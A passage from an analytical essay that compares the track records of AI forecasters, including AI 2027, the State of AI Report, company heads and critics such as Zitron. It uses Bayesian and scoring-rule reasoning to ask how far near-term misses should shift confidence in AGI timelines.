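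The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert in its surveys was also substantially underestimating progress.

### AI 2027 and the State of AI Report

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes with many figures how AI might progress to superintelligence. Its forecasts are about as bold as those of the company heads, but it includes intermediate steps that others can check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) divided the actual speed of progress on each measure by the speed in the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, which corresponds to a slip factor of roughly 1.5.

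That number depends on how one combines the measures. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and this made their own record look worse.

The largest shortfall among the benchmarks was in software engineering. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The authors thought most of their descriptive predictions were on pace too, including one that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. That is fairly close to what happened with Altman's forecast about agents, but graders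 have a lot of freedom in deciding whether such descriptions came true.

The State of AI Report has the longest record of any forecaster here, with 69 graded forecasts and a hit rate of 48%. It also breaks down its forecasts from 2018 to 2024 by subject. With half credit for partial hits, its forecasts scored 75% on industry, which covers products, adoption and company behavior, and 63% on research. This is the opposite of the pattern among the company heads. Its forecasts scored only 38% on investment and geopolitics. The report concludes that it was better at predicting what the people building AI would do within a year than what dealmakers and governments would do. But only ten forecasts were about industry and four each about investment and geopolitics, so one or two different outcomes would change these percentages a lot.

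Its most recent forecasts about agents at work were also too optimistic. In 2025 it predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases made by AI agents, and that spending on advertising aimed at agents would reach $5 billion. It found no evidence of either and marked the forecast as a miss.

### The skeptics' record

Gary Marcus made the only prediction in Taylor's set of 12 that she judged fully correct. He said in 2025 that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of the difficult tasks he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet. The bet runs to the end of 2027. Taylor thought AI could perhaps manage one of the tasks, a test of reading comprehension.

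Marcus deserves credit for naming a threshold and a date when many others expected rapid progress. But forecasts that something difficult won't happen within a few months are usually right, so judging how much skill his took would require knowing what odds well-informed people gave at the time.

Ed Zitron, a technology columnist and one of the most widely cited critics of AI, has done much worse. For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favoring right or wrong ones. Luu then read the posts behind them and removed predictions that couldn't be false, such as a claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. He found that Zitron was wrong about nearly everything that could be checked, and that Zitron's reasons were also wrong.

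In 2024 Zitron called Meta a dying company, but its revenue grew by 22% that year and again in 2025. He also said Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job. Gemini reached 750 million. Luu thinks that some of Zitron's wording implies at least 99.9999% confidence. At that confidence, the Gemini miss alone would put him about 19 bits behind someone who had said 50%, compared with 5.8 bits for Musk's two missed or nearly missed years. The figure shows how heavily the log score penalizes misplaced certainty, whether the forecaster is a skeptic or an optimist, but it isn't a serious measure of what Zitron believed.

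In the summer of 2024 Zitron wrote that generative AI was "peaking, if it hasn't already peaked". The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) considers his early case against the companies plausible, because their finances did depend on models getting much better and cheaper. The models then improved, and the price of GPT-4-level performance fell to about a thousandth of what it had been. By April 2026 Zitron suspected that Anthropic's revenue figures were false, and asked how revenue could have risen from $700 million a month in December to at least $2.3 billion in April. The growth surprised Anthropic too, since revenue had multiplied by 3.3 in four months and the company's own plan would have implied about 2.2.

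Zitron's later predictions are harder to check. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* notes that Luu documents wrong predictions up to November 2025, and that most later ones were either impossible to falsify or not yet due. Zitron wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time".

Zitron has at least said what would prove him wrong. *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble 3.0*, published in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, lists single-person software companies making billions of dollars, and the end of accounting, law and writing as careers. The first item closely resembles Amodei's prediction for 2026. But if no such company appears by the end of 2026, Amodei's miss won't prove Zitron right, since AI can be very useful and still fall far short of ending the legal profession.

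Fame distorts the skeptics' record too. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who argues that crisp, extreme positions win a following, while nuanced ones get no reaction or annoy both sides. Luu recommends a more careful critic of AI who has a much smaller audience. Comparing Musk with Zitron therefore means comparing two people who became prominent partly by sounding certain.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

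The State of AI Report scored 48%, while the company heads scored 20% under strict grading and 91% under charitable grading. These scores don't show who forecasts better, because the forecasters answered different questions. Someone who predicts events that normally happen 80% of the time, and is right about 80% of them, has shown no skill. A lower score of 50% would show considerable skill if the events normally happened only 20% of the time.

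The difficulty of forecasts varies widely even within one record. In 2019 the State of AI Report predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year. The leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million, so the forecast would have been right even if Waymo had driven ten times as far. Two years later the report predicted that ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, would reach a market value of $500 billion within 12 months. The company was worth about $165 billion when the forecast came due. Both forecasts count equally in the total. One of the nine open forecasts in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027". It has a date but none of the precision that the report normally requires.

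Graders also score the same predictions differently. Fans of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cite 86% accuracy for a set of his predictions, but Luu checked the same set and found 7%. A gap that large could reverse any ranking of the forecasters here.

A fair comparison needs people to answer the same questions at the same time, as experts and superforecasters did in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The public record allows only a few such comparisons between company heads and anyone else. On AI-written code, Greenblatt's forecast scored about one bit better than Amodei's. The next comparison between Greenblatt and Anthropic is on powerful AI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Greenblatt's estimate as about 6%, under a definition he made more precise himself. If Anthropic's "expect" meant 70%, Greenblatt will score 1.6 bits better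 than the company if powerful AI hasn't arrived by the end of March, and 3.5 bits worse if it has.

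## What a record of misses says about AGI dates

Nobody can check most AGI predictions for years, so readers have to judge them mainly by how the same speaker's earlier forecasts turned out. How much the misses should count depends on how many of them are independent and whether the mistake behind them also affects the AGI date.

### Two hits in eight claims

Suppose company leaders come in two types. Accurate leaders' dated claims come true 70% of the time, compared with 30% for inflating leaders, who either exaggerate for investors or sincerely expect too much. A reader can't tell which type a particular leader is, so she starts at even odds. She then sees two of his eight independent claims come true.

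An inflating leader is 7/3 times as likely to miss as an accurate one, and an accurate leader is 7/3 times as likely to score a hit. Hits and misses therefore cancel out one for one, and only the difference between them affects the odds:

$$\text{odds of inflation} = \left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{\text{misses} - \text{hits}} = \left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{6-2} \approx 30$$

At about 30 to 1, the reader should be 97% sure that the leader inflates.

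Real claims are rarely independent. A leader who overestimates how quickly better models turn into finished work will be wrong about code, engineers and office jobs for the same reason. Suppose the eight claims overlap so much that they carry only as much information as two. The exponent then falls from 4 to 1, the odds are 2.3 to 1, and the reader should be only 70% sure.

Statisticians have the same problem when they survey several members of one household. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two observations, then *n* of them are worth

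$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Eight claims are worth two if *ρ* is about 0.43. At that correlation, even a hundred more claims of the same kind would raise the total only to 2.3, while one claim on an unrelated subject would raise it to 3. Collecting more quotations about programming therefore adds very little to what a reader knows about Amodei.

Selection also weakens the evidence. Reporters mostly repeat bold claims, and even an accurate leader may get only half of those right. If the accurate leader gets 50% right and the inflating leader still gets 30%, two hits in eight independent claims favor inflation by only 2.7 to 1. With both selection and correlation, the odds fall to 1.3 to 1, so the reader learns almost nothing from the record.

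The pooled record of the companies and their heads shows how much the assumed hit rates matter. The strict verdicts, with 2 hits and 8 misses, would give odds of 161 to 1 for inflation, while the charitable verdicts, with 10 hits and 1 miss, would give about 2,050 to 1 for accuracy. Both results are absurd, because the assumed hit rates of 70% for an accurate leader and 30% for an inflating one can't hold for both readings. On the charitable reading, an inflating leader would have scored nearly as well as an accurate one. The strict verdicts are more informative, but even a leader with excellent judgment would miss many strict tests if he said something "may" happen and meant only that.

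Leaders who inflate their forecasts are sometimes right, so even strong evidence that a leader inflates should lower trust in his next forecast only to a point. A reader who knows nothing about a leader would give his claim a 50% chance of coming true. For his next claim of the same kind, she should lower that to 42% if she is 70% sure that he inflates, and to 31% if she is 97% sure.

### Correcting Amodei's date

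A reader who thinks a leader's dates are too early can try to correct them. If AI began writing 90% of Anthropic's merged code 9 to 15 months after Amodei's forecast, as Greenblatt expected, the milestone took 2 to 3.3 times as long as Amodei predicted. In the same March 2025 interview, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, Amodei said it would take "another two years, three years, maybe four years" to get models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields. He said these models would also be able to do basically any remote work, including tasks that take months. His range runs from March 2027 to March 2029.

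One correction multiplies his two to four years by the slip factor. Another adds the delay, which Greenblatt estimated at 4.5 to 10.5 months. The table also shows the results for the longer delay that Anthropic's later figures suggest.

| Basis for the delay | Slip factor | Date after multiplying | Date after adding the months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's expectation in October 2025 | 2 to 3.3 | 2029 to 2038 | mid-2027 to early 2030 |
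| Anthropic's figures for May and September 2026 | 3.1 to 4 | 2031 to 2041 | about the start of 2028 to spring 2030 |

The two methods are special cases of one formula, in which *t* is the predicted time and *T* the actual time:

$$T = a + b\,t$$

Multiplying assumes that *a* is zero, and adding assumes that *b* is 1. One late forecast gives a single equation with two unknowns, so the code forecast can't show which method is right.

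Multiplying makes sense if Amodei was wrong about speed. A driver who expects to average 100 kilometers an hour but averages 50 will take twice as long as he expected, however far he goes. Adding makes sense if something caused a fixed delay, as when the driver sets off an hour late. For example, Anthropic's engineers may have needed some months to reorganize their work around agents, and they won't need those months again before a model can match a Nobel laureate.

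Some evidence suggests that forecasts overestimate the speed of AI progress. The measures in the AI 2027 scenario advanced at about 65% of the predicted rate, and applying that rate to Amodei's AGI forecast would move his range to between spring 2028 and spring 2031. This correction draws on many measures, but they test a different forecast from his. Amodei's one settled forecast of similar length, his 2023 claim that a model would seem like an educated person within two to three years, came true on time. A correction based on that claim would leave his AGI date unchanged.

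Multiplying also gives inconsistent results when a speaker repeats a date. In early 2026 Amodei gave about even odds to a "country of geniuses" within one to three years, which again meant 2027 to 2029. Multiplying from this later start gives 2028 to 2036 instead of 2029 to 2038, though he named practically the same years. Adding gives about the same range both times.

For a date several years away, adding the months is probably too lenient, since a speaker who misjudged the next six months may well have also misjudged the following years. But multiplying by 2 to 3.3 relies far too much on one short forecast. A four-month delay in releasing a model can double a four-month forecast but hardly changes a four-year one. The forecast about code is also famous partly because it missed, and its slip factor is above 4.6 if it covered all code in the world. Amodei's remark about ASL-3 had a slip factor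 of 0.2 on the charitable reading.

Both corrections are also flawed because they move the whole range and leave no chance of an early arrival. Amodei had already allowed for a delay by giving his range only a 70% to 80% probability and saying that people might spend "the next ten years laughing" at him. A more sensible correction would lower the probability inside his range and spread the rest over later years, while keeping some for 2027 and 2028.

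### Does an error about code carry over to AGI?

If one mistaken belief caused most of a leader's wrong predictions, those misses are weak evidence about his character but good evidence against that belief. They matter for his AGI date if that date depends on the same belief.

Amodei's AGI date evidently rests at least in part on the same trends as his near-term predictions. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that his group at OpenAI had noticed around 2019 that models improve across the board with more computing and data. He said that "the same exponential trends, the same arguments" behind the group's early predictions also pointed to Nobel-level models within a few years. If those trends led him to expect too much of AI coding, they may also have led him to expect AGI too soon.

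But his method has also had successes. The models of 2019 could barely produce a coherent paragraph, and anyone who extended the trend did much better than people who expected it to stop. The miss on code could also come from a later step in the reasoning, where he inferred how much of the work a model would do from what it could do. That defense works fairly well for the part of his forecast about intellect, since AI has advanced extremely fast in mathematics. It works less well for the part about doing "any remote work", which requires reliability that agents still lack.

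Incentives are another reason to expect similar errors. An early date helps a company that raises money on the promise of AGI, as long as nobody can check the date yet. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt worried that if Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 proved wrong, the company wouldn't admit it, or would admit it late instead of revising the forecast during 2026. Anthropic still doesn't appear to have withdrawn the date.

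Having a stake in a forecast doesn't always lead people to exaggerate. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked whether specialists in nuclear proliferation overstated the risk that made their field important. Both specialists and other forecasters overestimated it, but the specialists did so less. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. However, the researchers had promised the forecasters anonymity, so nobody could win funding or fame with an alarming answer, whereas a chief executive speaking in public has much more to gain.

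Managers may also be too optimistic about their own projects even when they aren't trying to impress anyone. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. People imagine each step going well and leave out the interruptions. Zuckerberg's forecast for Meta's coding agents fits the pattern, because he was predicting a project he ran, and he later said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. Anthropic was too cautious when it planned its computing capacity, but an overly optimistic plan could have bankrupted the company, while Amodei risks little beyond some ridicule by giving an early AGI date. The usual remedy is to look up how long similar projects took, which is hard to do for AGI.

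The date was the only bold part of Amodei's forecast about AI's share of code. Predicting the direction took little skill, because by March 2025 hardly anyone who followed the field doubted that the share would rise. People who think the misses don't carry over to AGI dates often argue that the leaders were right about the direction and wrong only about the month, which would hardly matter for a date years away. This is true if the delay is the same however far ahead the forecast looks, which is also the assumption behind correcting an AGI date by adding months.

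They can also point to private information, such as the test results behind Amodei's remark about ASL-3. That information should help most in predicting the next model or two, and especially the company's own operations. Amodei's forecast about code was near-term and covered Anthropic's own work, but it missed even for code merged at Anthropic. Private information is presumably less help in predicting a date three or four years away, because the models in question don't exist yet.

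The best reason to treat AGI dates differently from the missed predictions is that companies take years to adopt new tools. A system in a data center could match Nobel Prize winners before most firms had changed how they work, so slow adoption wouldn't make a forecast about abilities wrong. But slow adoption can't explain the whole record, because four of the eight strict misses were about what AI could do. Many early AGI dates also depend on AI speeding up AI research. That would require the companies to hand much of their research over to AI, and OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the longer tasks they attempt alone.

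The misses should therefore lower confidence most in forecasts that require AI to do whole jobs dependably, and less in forecasts about solving hard problems whose answers a computer can check.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers can test whether near-term accuracy is a guide to long-term views if enough people answer both near-term and long-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes such a test. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

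According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated the questions again before each member submitted a final forecast. Participants had incentives to be accurate and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

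By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
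| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Progress was much faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts. If we treat each group's figure as a single forecast, the experts lead by 6 bits over the four questions, or odds of about 64 to 1. But the four results share a cause, just as the company heads' misses do. If we count them as one question of average size, the experts' lead falls to 1.5 bits, or 2.8 to 1.

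Experts don't always predict AI progress better than others do. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The forecasters underestimated progress that year and again in the follow-up contest, but experts underestimated it even more, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

The tournament's experts were more accurate than its superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, which suggests that they may simply have expected faster progress in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters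 0.32 million.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat simple rules that predict no change or extend the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or trends that continued.

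The Forecasting Research Institute then compared participants' near-term accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who had been right about 2025 were about as worried about the long-term future as people who had been wrong.

This is a reason for caution about heavily discounting an AGI date because of near-term misses, but the tournament didn't test exactly that. An estimate of AI risk by 2100 depends on how dangerous AI will be as well as on when it arrives, so two people who agree on an AGI date can still disagree completely about the risk. The questions also can't distinguish optimists from pessimists if both gave similar answers for 2025. The participants were not company heads, whose short-term forecasts may go wrong for different reasons.

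A closer test is due in 2030, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the experts will gain 3.2 bits on the superforecasters, and if he hasn't, they will lose only about 0.1.

The Forecasting Research Institute plans a similar comparison with a newer panel. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts of AI's performance on a hard programming benchmark in 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of it. Once the results are in, the institute wants to identify the most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other subjects.

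### Forecasts over 10 and 25 years

Superforecasters earned their reputation in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in which most questions were about events one to six months away (Muehlhauser 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*). Amodei's forecast on code covered about the same range. When superforecasters put AGI in the 2040s, they are therefore at least as far outside what they have shown they can do as Amodei is outside his own tested record when he gives his AGI date.

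Muehlhauser was working for a grantmaker that wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He looked for old forecasts to grade but learned little, because most were vague, gave no probabilities and had no simple baseline for comparison. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asked whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count. People now have much the same problem with AGI. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies had ever gone back to check their forecasts.

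Tetlock and colleagues avoided most of these problems by scoring forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasters gave probabilities that certain countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997, that certain borders would change.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057, and they kept an advantage over the longer periods. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage, with 0.097 against 0.092. With each extra year, errors about borders grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about proliferation. So whether forecasting skill lasts over longer periods seems to depend on the subject.

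It is hard to say which subject AGI resembles. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and AI changes very fast. Their samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They also acknowledge that they tilted the test toward success by asking fairly easy questions about a calm period of history.

Their forecasts of nuclear war show another limit on the usefulness of a good record. The proliferation specialists put the 25-year risk at 11%, against 18% for the others, and scored better because no such war happened. But the two groups nearly agreed on the longer-range risks, giving 29% and 30% for 50 years and 40% and 42% for 100 years, so knowing who had been more accurate didn't help anyone choose between those forecasts. Forecasters do disagree a great deal about AGI dates, but hardly anyone has a tested record at the relevant range.

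### Choosing between early and late dates

Evidence against the company heads' early AGI dates isn't automatically evidence for any particular later date, including those that many generalist forecasters prefer.

Suppose a reader gives 40% to AGI by the end of 2029, 30% to the 2030s, and 30% to 2040 or later (including never). After seeing the company heads' misses, she halves the first probability to 20%. Without other evidence, she should divide the other 20 points between the two later periods in proportion to their existing probabilities, which raises each to 40%. She now considers 2040 or later twice as likely as a date by the end of 2029, but still no more likely than the 2030s.

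She should then check the generalists' record the same way. Superforecasters gave the AI results that occurred by 2025 less than a 10% chance on average, so she might also halve the weight she gives the late dates.

| AGI arrives | At first | After discounting the company heads | After discounting the generalists too |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2029 | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
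| 2040 or later, or never | 30% | 40% | 25% |

The second discount slightly raises the probability of an early date, because the percentages have to add up to 100%. The halving is arbitrary in both cases, and the tournament's near-zero correlations are a reason to make both discounts smaller. A generalist may also have reasons for a late date that benchmark scores don't affect, such as doubts about whether AI will become reliable at work that can't be checked automatically. A reader who finds those reasons convincing should give the late dates more weight on that basis, not because Amodei was wrong about code.

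Greenblatt, for example, rejected an insider's forecast without moving to a very late date. In the October 2025 post where he judged that the forecast about code had failed, he put his median for the full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company around the start of 2032. He also thought it plausible that this would happen before 2029.
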